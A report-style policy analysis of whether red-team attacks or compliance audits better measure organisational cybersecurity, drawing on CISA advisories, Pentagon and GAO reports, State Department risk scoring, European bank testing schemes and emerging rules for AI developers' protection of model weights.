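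An audit could therefore have found many of the individual weaknesses, but probably not the route that connected them. An auditor would have listed an overdue patch and some old passwords as separate findings. A manager could reasonably have scheduled both fixes for the following year, without knowing that testers could combine such weaknesses to take over most of the network.

### A required control that worked

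A year earlier, another CISA team ran a three-month test of a large critical infrastructure organization at the organization's request. In advisory AA23-059A, CISA (2023) credits the organization with "a mature cyber posture", which is CISA's own judgement and not a federal rating. The organization still failed to detect the team, even when the testers tried to set off a response.

The team sent tailored phishing emails to seven people and got onto the computers of two. A second round of emails gave it lasting access to a third computer. From there it moved to a misconfigured server, took over the domain and spread to several sites around the country. It gained full control of workstations connected to its assigned targets, two sensitive business systems, but never got into either system.

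At one of the two systems, multifactor authentication stopped the team. This control requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. The testers had found what looked like working passwords on an administrator's computer, but when they tried to log in, they needed a passcode they did not have. Federal agencies must use multifactor authentication, and two of the core IG metrics measure how widely they do. The standard in those metrics is a phishing-resistant form, which a passcode usually isn't, so even a weaker form of the control helped here.

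The result does not prove that the system was secure, because the attack phase ended before the team could try a way around the passcode prompt. CISA's testers thought they could have used connections that employees had already opened, which would not have required another code. They also had a plausible plan for reaching the other system but ran out of time. Still, the prompt kept them out of the first system for the rest of the attack phase, at an organization where nobody had noticed them. In a smaller example from SILENTSHIELD, the agency's identity management system blocked several common ways of reusing stolen logins, so the testers had to look for accounts that the agency had forgotten to enroll.

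## How far can an adversarial test be trusted as a measure of security?

A red team that reaches its target has proved that a route to it existed. But a test result also depends on the testers' skill, the time they had and the rules they worked under, so a failure to get in proves little about an organization's security. Red-team results are therefore not a definitive standard for judging compliance ratings.

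Many of these limits appear in a three-month test that a critical infrastructure organization requested. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (advisory AA24-326A, 2024) describes how the red team began without inside knowledge and sent tailored phishing emails to 13 people. One recipient ran two malicious programs, but a security control that the team hadn't known about stopped both from giving the team access.

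The team then searched the organization's internet-facing machines and found an old, unpatched service with a publicly known flaw. It also found a web shell, a small program that lets anyone who finds it run commands on a web server. According to the advisory's summary, a third party had left the shell behind in an earlier security assessment. The shell's origin is less certain in the detailed account, where the organization's defenders hadn't known about it and thought it was probably left over from a program that invites outsiders to look for flaws. The team got in through the shell and immediately told its contacts at the organization.

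Within a week, the team had lasting access to four Linux servers. About two weeks after getting in, it took over a domain controller, the server that manages logins for the whole Windows network. It later reached several sensitive business systems but found no path to the network that held the industrial equipment.

### When nearly everyone fails

CISA writes that its red teams usually gain access to the system that controls Windows accounts. If testers can do this almost everywhere, the result doesn't rank anyone. Suppose they succeed at 95 percent of organizations. Two organizations picked at random would get different results only

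2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5 percent

of the time. In roughly nine comparisons out of ten, a pass-or-fail verdict couldn't tell a regulator which organization was more secure.

The remedy is to score more than whether the testers succeeded. The testers gained control of the Windows domain in all three CISA tests in the table, but the organizations performed quite differently.

| Test | How the team got in | What defenders did | Sensitive systems |
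|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure organization, AA23-059A | Phishing | Missed the team, even when it tried to provoke a response | Team entered neither of its two targets |
| Civilian agency, SILENTSHIELD | Unpatched server and phishing | Operations center missed the team for five months | Team entered some of the most sensitive servers |
| Infrastructure organization, AA24-326A | Web shell, after phishing failed | Cut the team back to four machines, after a warning from CISA | Team entered several, but not the industrial network |

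The organization in AA24-326A responded best, while the one in AA23-059A protected its targets best. Anyone combining these results into a single score would have to decide how much weight to give response and protection.

Four measurements would make test results more comparable: the targets the team reached, the time it needed to reach each one, the cost in labor and special tools, and the time before defenders noticed. The two times are most useful together. Defenders who notice the team after three days have a chance to stop it if it needs two weeks to reach a database, but they are too late if it needs only two days.

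Scorers would also have to record any help that either side received. In AA24-326A, the defenders began hunting for intruders only after CISA officially notified the organization of the flaw and the web shell, which a real attacker would not have done. The defenders then removed much of the team's access over several weeks, until the team and its contacts decided that the defenders should stand down and only report what they saw. Anything the team reached after that point shows what was technically reachable, but not what the team could have reached against active defenders.

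The Pentagon has already tracked some of these measures over time. DOT&E analyzed exercises from fiscal 2014 to 2017 and found that defenders had become better at detecting red teams but needed to process reported incidents faster and more accurately. Even a pass-or-fail result can sometimes distinguish the best-defended networks. In fiscal 2022, DOT&E reported at least two military commands where red teams couldn't break into the headquarters network, or couldn't move around in it after being given access.

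### Skill, rules and starting position

The same network can pass one test and fail another because the testers differ. DOT&E described a large gap in fiscal 2022 between the Pentagon's red teams and advanced attackers, and attributed it to limited tools, weaknesses in tactics, too little time on the network, poor planning of whole campaigns and unrealistic rules. Most exercises and tests lasted one or two weeks. Much of the intelligence on how foreign hackers work was also too highly classified for the teams meant to imitate them to see.

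These limits make a test too easy to pass, but other conditions make it too easy to fail, particularly letting the testers start inside the network. The Census Bureau objected to its red team's claim of unauthorized access for this reason. A report therefore has to include where the testers started, what they knew and what the rules prohibited.

A successful attack can support a firm conclusion if the reader knows the test conditions. If an ordinary team with two weeks and public tools gets in from outside, a foreign intelligence service with a year could almost certainly get in too. But a team's failure to get in doesn't show that a stronger attacker would also fail. DOT&E warned in fiscal 2018 that tests without a fully representative attacker can leave network owners with a "false sense of confidence".

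### One route among many

A red team has little reason to look for a second way in once it has found one. The team in the 2024 advisory found 42 machines, not counting domain controllers, with a setting that stores the login tickets of anyone who connects. An attacker who controls such a machine can use those tickets to impersonate the users. The team needed only one of the 42 to take over the domain, and fixing that one alone would have left 41 others open to the same attack.

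A good report reduces this problem by describing the kind of weakness as well as the particular route. The advisory gives the count of 42 and recommends limiting the setting to machines that need it. It also reports that the team found 61 private login keys on a shared drive holding hundreds of users' home folders. Managers can then look for exposed keys everywhere. The Social Security Administration (SSA) might have searched for its own weaknesses in the same way after its first break-in.

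Testers can also work openly with the defenders to list as many weaknesses as possible before a red team attacks, as in the Pentagon's two-phase procedure. Another option is to close the first route the red team finds and ask it to look for a second. Both take more time, and neither proves that the testers have found every weakness.

### What a pass proves

Some simple statistics show how little a failed attack proves. Suppose every attack has the same chance p of success, and the attacks are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that all of n attacks fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

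(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Failed attacks in a row | Upper bound on the chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

After one failed attack, the evidence is still compatible with an attack that works 19 times out of 20. The upper bound isn't an estimate, and the true chance may be much lower, but the test can't establish that. Even 20 failures leave room for trouble, because real organizations face many attackers. If each attack had a 14 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

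1 − 0.86^10 ≈ 0.78,

or 78 percent.

After n successful attacks in a row, the same method gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/n) on the chance that an attack succeeds. The bound is only 5 percent after one success, so a single break-in proves that a route existed but gives little information about how often an attack would work. It rises to 37 percent after three successes, like the auditors' takeovers of SSA's network from 2011 to 2013, so repeated tests of one organization are much more informative than a single test.

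Real tests are seldom independent, however. The same testers tend to bring the same tools and habits, so a defense that stops them once will probably stop them again. A team with different methods may still get through, as CISA's did in the SILENTSHIELD test. If five failed tests really involve only two different approaches, the bound is closer to

1 − 0.05^(1/2) ≈ 0.78

than to 45 percent. This kind of dependence makes a string of passes look better than it is.

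Some kinds of dependence between tests make a series of passes stronger evidence of security than the formula implies. A team that learns from its first failure comes back better prepared, so a second failure tells us more about the network's security. Defenders may also repair weaknesses between tests, which would make the current network safer than the one that passed earlier, though it also acquires new software and new flaws. Tests that share methods are probably the bigger problem in practice, so the formula usually overstates the security that a series of passes demonstrates. It also applies only to attackers like the testers, however many tests are run.

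### How to make a test easier to pass

Organizations have an incentive to game any test that has consequences, and an adversarial test gives them several ways to do it.

Advance notice lets defenders install overdue patches, cancel leave and watch the alarms more closely. Repairs that last can also improve security after the test, but a result from a week of special effort doesn't measure security during the rest of the year.

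An organization can also borrow skilled defenders for the duration of the test. This would probably improve its result, because DOT&E found in fiscal 2018 that successful defenses all had a knowledgeable operator with adequate tools. A tester who sees only the network wouldn't know that the operator was temporary, but comparing the staff on duty during the test with an ordinary month's roster would reveal it.

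There is better public evidence that tests are narrowed in scope, though not always in bad faith. In fiscal 2022 the Pentagon was moving important missions and classified data to commercial clouds, but DOT&E reported that the Pentagon's contracts didn't let it independently test the vendors' infrastructure. DOT&E's fiscal 2024 report still described testing in commercial clouds as a challenge. A red team could therefore find no flaws in a mission's own software without having tested the machines it ran on.

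A test can take place without producing the evidence it was meant to produce. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the 2024 operational test of an Air Force planning system called DCAPES. The Air Force's test center departed from the approved plan and collected only survey responses from an unrepresentative sample of users. DOT&E therefore couldn't judge whether the system would survive a cyberattack. The Air Force approved full deployment in December 2024 anyway.

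A regulator can make a test harder to game by choosing the test window without telling the defenders, and by approving the scope itself, as some financial supervisors do. It can also require the report to list everything the testers were not allowed to attack.

### When testing does damage

If the summary of the 2024 advisory is right that an earlier assessment left the web shell behind, that assessment made the organization less secure. Any criminal who scanned the server could have found the shell and used it as CISA's team did. CISA's team also created similar risks. It altered servers' startup scripts to keep its access and then restored the originals, but a careless team might have forgotten to restore one.

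A test can also disrupt the work it is supposed to protect. At one point, the defenders discovered that someone had taken over a server that managed many other machines. The team's contacts told them that the intruder was CISA. CISA writes that without that message, the organization would have had to shut the server down, which would have significantly affected its business. Defenders who know that a test is under way may also mistake a real intruder for one of the testers.

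Fear of such damage also limits what testers try, as it did with SSA's mainframe in 2015, so the systems where a failure would be most serious may get less scrutiny.

### Findings that nobody fixes

Security staff at the organization in the 2024 advisory had already found and reported the unpatched service, but leaders gave the repair low priority because they misjudged how likely an attack was and how much harm it could do. The red team mainly added proof that this judgement was wrong, and a test improves security only if such proof leads to repairs.

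The Pentagon inspector general's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020, DODIG-2020-067) examined whether military organizations and their red teams had corrected problems from a 2013 audit. It recommended that the head of US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, rank the unrepaired weaknesses that red teams had reported. The command was to fix the high-risk ones immediately and put any it couldn't fix into an approved repair plan.

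DoD OIG's entry on the federal inspectors general's website still listed that recommendation as open in June 2026, along with three others. The command may have fixed the weaknesses without completing the paperwork, so the listing doesn't prove that they remain. But more than six years after the audit, an outsider still can't confirm that they were fixed.

Repeated testing doesn't guarantee repairs either. DEAMS, an Air Force accounting system with up to 16,600 users, failed its cyber survivability assessment in 2015 and again after tests in fiscal 2017 and 2018. In July 2025, DOT&E stopped overseeing the program because all the testing needed for formal purchasing decisions was complete. DOT&E recommended that the Air Force keep testing the system's resistance to cyberattack, but its account of the program's history includes no later test that DEAMS passed.

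The best remedy is to attack again after the repairs, which DOT&E calls "find-fix-verify". A regulator can then also measure what share of the findings an organization has demonstrably repaired and how long the repairs took, which is more useful than a count of findings.

### Too few testers

Good tests need people who are in short supply. In fiscal 2022, 318 of the 6,218 systems at large civilian agencies went through a red-team exercise, according to GAO's figures. At that rate, it would take

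6,218 / 318 ≈ 20 years

to test every system once, even if agencies never tested the same one twice.

The Pentagon has far more experience with red teams but has also struggled to staff them. About a decade ago, it had some 50 red-team operators, roughly a third of the number needed, according to a Pentagon memo reported by Fox News. After the figure became public, 26 House members wrote to Ash Carter, then defense secretary, to ask for better pay, training and retention, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon’s cyberwarriors aren’t ‘keeping pace’ with adversaries*.

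The shortage of red-team staff continued in fiscal 2021. DOT&E funded long campaigns at six commands that year, but there were so few planners and operators that it called the work more "part-time" than persistent. Breaking Defense (2022) quoted the office's complaint that red teams were "stretched thin by high demand".

The most recent assessment, the *Test and Evaluation Resources* chapter of DOT&E's annual report published in March 2026, calls for more red teams and more trained testers to meet rising demand, and says that the existing teams must be fully staffed. It doesn't say how many operators there are either. One of the recommendations still open from 2020 asked the Pentagon to work out how many red teams it needs and how many people each should have. The Pentagon has since at least set common rules in DoD Instruction 8585.01, which covers how to prioritize missions, validate testers'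 skills and report findings (Edwards, *Pentagon Defines Scope, Authorities of Cyber Red Teams*, May 2024).

The office that oversees the tests has shrunk as well. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives its authorized civilian positions before and after a reorganization that the defense secretary ordered in May 2025:

| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
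| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |

These employees plan and assess tests, so the figures don't measure the number of red-team operators. The cyber program recovered most of its positions, but the office as a whole got back only about a quarter of those it had lost. The office oversaw 265 weapons and other programs in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. Staff told GAO that they had more programs to handle, some outside their expertise, and that this increased the risk of undocumented problems in weapons delivered to troops.

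### What only a compliance assessment covers

There are too few testers to red-team most systems in a given year. A compliance assessment can at least cover the same basic facts about every system, such as who owns it, whether it still gets patches and what data it holds. Auditors look closely at only a sample, but a complete inventory may reveal a forgotten server that no tester needed to use in an attack.

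Recovery planning is also easier to assess with an audit than with a red team. A red team would have to destroy data or shut down a service to test it fully, and DOT&E noted in fiscal 2022 that military exercises seldom allow realistic effects of that kind. An auditor can ask when the agency last restored a system from its backups, how long the restoration took and whether anyone checked the restored data.

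Red teams can imitate a dishonest employee by starting with an ordinary login. This tests what the employee could do, but not whether the agency should have hired that person or whether it removes access when someone leaves. SSA's auditors found a lapse of this kind involving a contractor's employee, which a hacker with a stolen password would have had no reason to notice.

Supply chains are hard for testers to assess because a client can't authorize an attack on another company. An auditor can still read the contracts to see which security duties the suppliers have accepted, and check whether the agency knows who its suppliers are. SSA's auditors found, for example, that the agency had undercounted its cloud services.

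## What happened when governments moved from checklists toward testing?

Several governments have tried to rely less on checklists. Some scored networks more often, some let a penetration test replace paperwork, and some required attack tests. These reforms are rough natural experiments, because the same organizations worked under both the old and new rules. A good comparison would need similar attacks on the same networks before and after the change, but the reformers mostly measured other things, such as their own risk scores or how long it took to approve a system.

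### Letter grades from the House

Between 2000 and 2008, House members who oversaw federal agencies gave them public letter grades for computer security. The later grades drew on the agencies' FISMA reports, so an agency earned points for accredited systems, trained staff and tested contingency plans. The government-wide grade rose from F for 2002 to C for 2007.

The grades made weak security embarrassing, which a long FISMA report rarely did. But calculating them didn't require anyone to attack a network, and other evidence from those years doesn't show that agencies became safer. In 2009, GAO's Gregory Wilshusen told the U.S. House of Representatives that agencies had reported more than 16,800 security incidents in fiscal 2008, up from about 5,500 in fiscal 2006. Better reporting may explain much of that increase, so the figures don't show that security got worse either.

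USAID earned an A+ for 2004. John Streufert, its acting chief information officer at about that time, testified for the agency at a U.S. House hearing. He later became chief information security officer at the State Department, which had some of the worst grades in government.

A 2021 Senate report also used letter grades and gave USAID a B. That May, Microsoft said hackers had breached USAID systems to target 3,000 email accounts at more than 150 organisations, according to The Washington Times (2021). The hackers had taken over the agency's account at an outside mass-mailing service, so the breach is weak evidence about the security of USAID's own network.

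### The State Department's risk scores

Streufert objected to accreditation because it was expensive and went out of date. He told a trade conference in 2009 that State had compiled 95,000 pages of accreditation reports over six years, at $1,400 a page, or about $130 million. Route Fifty (2009) reported that much of the data was old by the time staff had written it down.

At the time, agencies had to reaccredit each system every three years. But penetration tests at the State Department had shown that 80 percent of successful attacks used known vulnerabilities, which a scanner can find at any time. In 2008 the department therefore began scanning its computers continually and grading each embassy and office on the results. Local administrators, who could fix the machines, became responsible for their site's grade.

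In spring 2009, Streufert told the U.S. House that overall risk on State's main unclassified network had fallen since July 2008 by nearly 80 percent at overseas sites and 55 percent at domestic ones. The embassy in Kolonia, Micronesia, had an A+. In a written statement to a House subcommittee in March 2010, he put the reductions for the year to July 2009 at nearly 90 percent overseas and 89 percent at home. He also said at the conference that State had cut the cost of accreditation by 62 percent because the scans kept its security data up to date.

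The domestic figure moved remarkably fast. A fall of 55 percent leaves 45 percent of the original score, and a fall of 89 percent leaves 11 percent, so the score must have dropped by another

1 − 11/45 ≈ 76 percent

within a few months. Administrators can do that if one patch removes the same flaw from thousands of machines. A change in how the department calculated scores could do it too.

The State Department did not abolish accreditation. Streufert told the subcommittee that the scores were "supplementing" FISMA reports, and said at the conference that Congress might not need to change the law.

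### How State calculated the scores

GAO's *Information Security* (2011) explains the method. The program, called iPost, collected data from several scanning tools and gave every Windows computer points for its weaknesses in ten categories. More points meant more risk. These are some of the rules that applied in August 2010:

| Weakness | Points |
|---|---|
| Known vulnerability | Up to 10 each, depending on severity |
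| Missing patch | 3 for low risk, 6 for medium, 9 for high, 10 for critical |
| Outdated antivirus file | 6 a day, after 6 days' grace |
| User password more than 60 days old | 1 a day |
| No vulnerability scan for 15 days | 5, plus 1 for each further week |

The program divided each site's total points by its number of computers, so that a large embassy could compete fairly with a small one. It then turned the average into a letter grade. State sent warning letters to sites that had a C-minus or worse for three months in a row. From April 2009 to March 2010, 62 of 483 sites received a letter, although GAO found six others that should have received one too.

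State set the weights largely by judgement. Four penalized days with an old antivirus file counted 24 points against a site, more than two missing critical patches. That might be the right priority, but State couldn't show how far it had considered how likely an attack was or how much harm it would do. The department took standard severity scores from a national database and used a formula to widen the gap between the worst flaws and the rest, but it did not adjust the scores for its own network.

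Under State's rule for missed scans, a computer's score could improve even though nothing on the computer had changed. If a computer went unscanned for long enough, State deleted its old results and penalized it only for the missing scan. A computer with two of the worst vulnerabilities, worth 20 points, could therefore drop to about 5 points, and it would take another 15 weeks to return to 20. GAO does not report that anyone exploited this rule.

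### What GAO made of the reduction

GAO's main warning, which applies directly to the 90 percent claim, was that a lower score did not necessarily mean lower risk. Officials curved the scores to promote fairness. When a site could not solve a problem, they granted an exception and moved the points to another unit. They also transferred responsibility for some overseas computers to domestic offices.

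Transfers can't explain the whole reduction, because overseas and domestic scores both fell by about 90%, but curving could have lowered both. GAO did not publish a corrected figure, so the share of the reduction that came from repairs is unknown.

The data had gaps as well. Each computer was due for a vulnerability scan every seven days. GAO checked 120 weekly scans, covering 15 sites over eight weeks in the summer of 2010. Only 7 percent of the scans reached every Windows computer at the site. Another 54 percent reached between 80 and 99 percent of them, while 28 percent reached fewer than 40 percent. At ten of the 15 sites, the scanner checked no computers in at least one week. Scans sometimes missed computers because they were switched off.

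GAO also found that department-wide reports gave totals of anywhere from about 84,000 to 121,000 computers. The denominator matters when the score is an average. The same number of points spread over 121,000 computers instead of 84,000 gives a score that is

1 − 84/121 ≈ 31 percent

lower. GAO doesn't say that this happened to the published scores, but an error of that size is large enough to matter.

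Even accurate scores would have covered only part of the network. They left out firewalls, databases, mainframes and about 5,000 routers and switches. They also left out physical security, staff vetting and plans for outages, because the scanning tools couldn't measure them.

GAO still thought the program had improved security. Accreditation tested the main network's controls every three years, whereas the scans produced new information every few days or weeks. Of the 40 officials who answered GAO's survey, 31 looked at the results at least once a week, and most found the scores helpful in deciding what to fix first. One official said he used his grade to decide whether to work on vulnerabilities or something else. That saves effort if the grade is right, but weaknesses the score doesn't cover can wait indefinitely.

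State accepted some of GAO's recommendations and rejected others. Its chief financial officer, James Millette, replied that securing every area GAO had listed was "impossible and impracticable", according to Nextgov's *GAO raps State's computer security monitoring program* (2011). His objection was reasonable, because State would never have started the program if it had waited until it could measure everything. But it only justifies using the program to prioritize repairs, not treating the score as the department's total risk.

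### What happened at State afterward

The department's wider security program remained weak. Nextgov's *State Department IG highly critical of IT sub-bureau* (2013) reported that the inspector general had found 52 of the department's 309 systems, about 17 percent, running on expired authorizations that year, some more than two years old. State had kept the old authorization process alongside the new scores but was not carrying it out properly.

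Soon afterward, the State Department Office of Inspector General sent senior officials a management alert about recurring weaknesses in the department's information security program. Reviewers had flagged some of these weaknesses as early as 2011, according to The Washington Times (2014).

In 2015 auditors reported that State had failed to set up a continuous monitoring program and was waiting for tools from the Department of Homeland Security, according to Federal Times' *Poor org structure led to weak info security at State* (2015). This is surprising because Homeland Security had partly based its own design on State's. The finding suggests that State had not built its scans of Windows computers into a complete program, but it doesn't prove that the scans had stopped, because the auditors were applying a broader standard. They had found similar weaknesses since 2010, and they blamed the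 chief information officer's weak position in the organisation.

That problem persisted after the scoring program was no longer well known. A central office can grade only the computers it knows about, and GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) describes bureaus that bought much of their own equipment and managed many of their own systems, with poor communication between them and the chief information officer.

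Break-ins don't show whether the scores helped. In 2023 Chinese hackers stole 60,000 emails from senior State Department officials, according to Dark Reading's *Cybersecurity Gaps Plague US State Department, GAO Report Warns*. They got in through a failure at Microsoft, which scans of the department's own machines would not have found. The department's analysts were the first to notice the theft, so it did well at detection in this case.

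In the State experiment, frequent scores probably led administrators to fix known Windows flaws faster. The Pentagon's tests suggest that such repairs make a network somewhat harder to enter. But State already had penetration testers in 2009, and Streufert didn't compare in his testimony what they could reach before and after the scoring began. That comparison would have been much better evidence than the 90 percent figure.

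### The Air Force's fast track

The State Department's program measured security more often but did not use test attacks to decide whether a system was safe to run. In March 2019, the Air Force introduced a "fast track" that let an official decide whether to authorize a system based on a security baseline, an assessment such as a penetration test, and a plan for continuous monitoring. The ordinary authorization process could take 18 months, according to Inside Defense's *Air Force's revamped ATO policy aims to deliver greater cybersecurity faster*.

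Frank Konieczny, the Air Force's chief technology officer, told Nextgov's Aaron Boyd why the service wanted a faster process. Of the Risk Management Framework, he said, "It doesn't mean you're secure, it means you're compliant." Nextgov's *Air Force’s New Fast-Track Process Can Grant Cybersecurity Authorizations In One Week* (2019) reports that project owners would fill in most of the controls automatically and then run a penetration test on the system. If the testers did not succeed, the system was ready to go.

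The memo left much to the authorizing official's discretion. Holtzman (2021) stresses in a set of Air Force slides that the fast track was not a new process and that officials could already make such risk-based decisions. The penetration test was only an example of an acceptable assessment, so a fast-track approval did not necessarily include one.

The Air Force excluded the hardest cases from its fast track, which was unsuitable for weapons. Bill Marion, the deputy chief information officer, wrote that systems not prepared for a strong penetration test were also poor candidates. Excluding such systems was sensible, but it makes the results hard to interpret. If fast-track systems later suffered fewer break-ins than others, the reason might be that their builders had designed them well from the start.

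The early evidence was about speed. FedScoop reported that, about a month after the policy began, one system had gone through the process in five weeks. That was much faster than 18 months but slower than the one week in the Nextgov headline. It was also a single case, and it didn't show how secure the system was.

One failed attack is weak evidence that a system is secure, as the statistics on repeated tests show, and here the system's owner had an interest in the outcome. The scheme therefore depends on continuous monitoring after approval, which Federal News Network described as the new part of the process. But this monitoring mostly finds changed settings and missing patches, so it could miss a new attack route that combines several small weaknesses.

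The fast track did not end the delays across the military. In April 2025 the Pentagon announced another accelerated process for approving software, which would use AI tools to shorten a procedure that still took months or years, according to Waterman (2025), in *Acting Pentagon CIO Signing Off on New, Faster Cyber Rules for Contractors*. *Outpaced*, by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), attributes the delays, which reformers had failed to end in more than a decade, to a mixture of legal authorities, governance structures and competing incentives. An official who approves a system quickly may get little credit if all goes well and much of the blame after a break-in, so officials who are given discretion may not use it.

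### Newer Pentagon rules and federal cloud approvals

In March 2024 the Pentagon replaced its Command Cyber Readiness Inspections, which gave a percentage score for compliance, with Cyber Operational Readiness Assessments. The new assessments give more weight to the weaknesses that attackers commonly exploit and to the outer edge of the network. Assessors still inspect rather than attack, so the checklist is more relevant but is still not an adversarial test.

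In September 2025 the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, a successor to the Risk Management Framework. It has five phases, from design to operation, and relies heavily on automation and continuous monitoring. One phase is for testing, including stress tests before a system becomes fully operational. It is too early to judge the construct by results, because it is only about a year old and replacing a framework across thousands of systems takes much longer than that.

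Civilian agencies have had a firmer testing requirement for cloud services. FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes these services, requires an outside assessor to run a penetration test before a service of moderate or high sensitivity is approved, and every year after that. The testers must try several prescribed attack routes, such as phishing the supplier's staff and crossing from one customer's data into another's. FedRAMP's current baselines for services at these sensitivity levels also include red-team exercises.

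The cloud company chooses and pays the assessor from a list of accredited firms, which gives the assessor a reason to keep its client happy. FedRAMP and the agencies that use the service can see the findings, and a company that leaves serious flaws open may lose its authorization, a stronger sanction than a civilian agency faces after a bad test of its own network. It is hard to tell how well the requirement works, because nearly every cloud service in federal use is supposed to meet it. Microsoft had held federal authorizations for years before the 2023 email theft, but it is impossible to tell from one failure how many others the tests prevented.

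Since March 2025 FedRAMP has also been developing a faster route called 20x, which replaces much of the written description of controls with automated checks. These checks resemble State's scans more than the Air Force's penetration test.

The FISMA metrics have changed less, and an inspector general can still finish the evaluation without a penetration test. GAO's fiscal 2022 figures for red-team exercises show how many systems were tested, but not how many the testers took over. An agency's figure therefore looks better when it holds more tests, whatever the testers find.

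### Fewer federal testers

While these rules called for more tests, the government cut the staff who carry out or oversee them. In early 2025 CISA ended contracts that had supplied some of its red-team members. One of the contractors said the cuts had removed more than 100 people. CISA replied that it had eliminated duplicated work and that its red team was still operating. Both accounts could be true, since a team can keep operating with far fewer people, but the team's remaining capacity is unclear. CISA as a whole lost roughly a third of its workforce during 2025.

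The Pentagon's operational test office also shrank that year, and by January 2026 it had regrown to only about half its original size. The cuts at CISA probably matter more for civilian agencies, because its red team can follow an attack from one agency's network into another's.

Cuts like these can make the government look safer, because fewer tests produce fewer findings. A fall in the number of successful red-team attacks is therefore meaningless unless we also know how many were attempted.

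### Regulators who require attacks

Financial supervisors in Europe have gone further than US civilian agencies in making attack tests part of regulation. The Bank of England launched CBEST in 2014 for banks and other firms whose failure could damage the financial system. The firm and its supervisors agree on which business services to test. A specialist company then studies who might attack the firm and how, and a second team imitates those attackers against the firm's live systems. Only a few people at the firm know about the test. At the end, the firm and its supervisors agree on a plan for fixing the weaknesses the test found.

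The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. National authorities could choose whether to adopt it, and in many countries firms took part voluntarily. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, made such tests compulsory, normally at least every three years, for the financial firms that authorities select. The detailed rules require at least 12 weeks of active attack, followed by an exercise in which the testers and defenders review the attack together.

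GovAssure, which the British government introduced for its own departments in 2023, is closer to a thorough compliance assessment than to these testing schemes, though it is often mentioned alongside them. A department assesses its important systems against a framework from the National Cyber Security Centre, and an outside reviewer checks the answers but isn't required to try to break into the systems.

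| Scheme | Who picks the testers or reviewers | Who sees the results | What follows a bad result | Evidence on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBEST | The firm, from accredited companies | The firm and its supervisors; the public gets anonymous themes | A repair plan that supervisors follow up | Similar weaknesses recur; no public scores |
| TIBER-EU | The firm, under the framework's standards | The firm and the authority overseeing the test | A repair plan; no pass or fail | No public before-and-after measure |
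| EU act's threat-led tests | The firm, within legal limits | The firm and its authority | A repair plan; penalties possible for breaking the rules | First three-year cycle unfinished |
| GovAssure | The department, from approved reviewers | The department and central government | An improvement plan | A clearer picture of weaknesses; improvement unproven |

All four schemes leave the hiring of testers to the organization being tested, but the financial schemes limit its choices. Supervisors have a say in what the testers attack, which makes it harder for a bank to leave out its weakest systems. The EU act lets some firms use their own staff as testers, but they must hire outsiders for every third test, and the largest banks must always use outsiders. The intelligence on likely attackers must always come from an outside company.

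None of the financial schemes has a pass mark. If testers get in, the bank has to repair the weaknesses but doesn't automatically pay a fine. This is probably one reason firms can tolerate realistic tests on live systems. If each successful attack brought a penalty, a bank would have a strong incentive to argue for a narrow scope and cautious testers. But a bank may also treat its findings as routine, so the value of the tests depends heavily on whether supervisors insist on the repairs.

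The Bank of England's published summaries of CBEST tests list many of the same weaknesses year after year, including poor control of passwords and accounts, badly configured or unpatched systems, and slow detection. CISA's red-team reports describe similar problems. The repetition doesn't mean that the tests have failed, because different firms take part in different years, the testers' methods improve, and the summaries don't follow a named bank from one test to the next. Supervisors hold reports that would show whether the same bank became harder to attack, but those reports are confidential.

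Britain's National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that GovAssure reviewers had assessed 58 critical government systems and found significant gaps, including low maturity in several fundamental controls. Departments also had at least 228 outdated "legacy" systems, and the government did not know how vulnerable these were to attack. One in three cybersecurity posts in government was vacant or filled by temporary staff.

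The government had aimed to make its critical functions much harder to attack by 2025, but auditors found it was far from that goal. GovAssure had only just exposed these weaknesses, so it was hardly the cause of them. Even without a red team, its outside reviews gave ministers better information than the departments' self-assessments had. But the reviews can't establish how many of those 58 systems an attacker could have taken over, or whether the departments' repairs have since made any of them harder to break into.

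## Do current rules for AI developers require audits, attacks or both?

Current rules mostly require audits or published descriptions of a company's security. Illinois will require an outside audit every year from 2028. None of the laws in the table below expressly requires an AI developer to let testers try to break into its network. A voluntary European code of practice comes closest, because it lists red-teaming among the ways a company should check its defenses.

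The rules apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These companies most need to protect their models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine what a model produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines and train away its safeguards.

AI rules often use "adversarial testing" to mean trying to make a model misbehave, for example by getting it to help with a cyberattack. A test like those federal agencies undergo would instead have testers try to reach the laboratory's model weights. A company could test its model thoroughly and still miss that an employee kept the password to the weights in an open folder.

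| Instrument | Security duty | Who checks | Does the check include a break-in attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adequate protection for the riskiest models and their physical infrastructure | European Commission | Not expressly; adversarial tests of the model are compulsory |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | A security goal that names the attackers to withstand, and measures to meet it | The company, outside reviewers and the Commission | Red-teaming is among the measures |
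| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of weights | The company; the state can sue | No |
| California SB 813, signed September 2026 | None | State-approved verifiers, if a company hires one | Not required |
| California AB 1405, signed September 2026 | None for developers; auditors must register by 2029 | Registered auditors, where an audit takes place | Not required |
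| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of weights | A new state office | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of weights | An independent auditor, every year | Not required, though an auditor could include one |
| White House accord (voluntary), September 2026 | Controls on models' behavior, including unintended hacking | Internal staff, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee | Left open |

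### Europe's duty to protect the model

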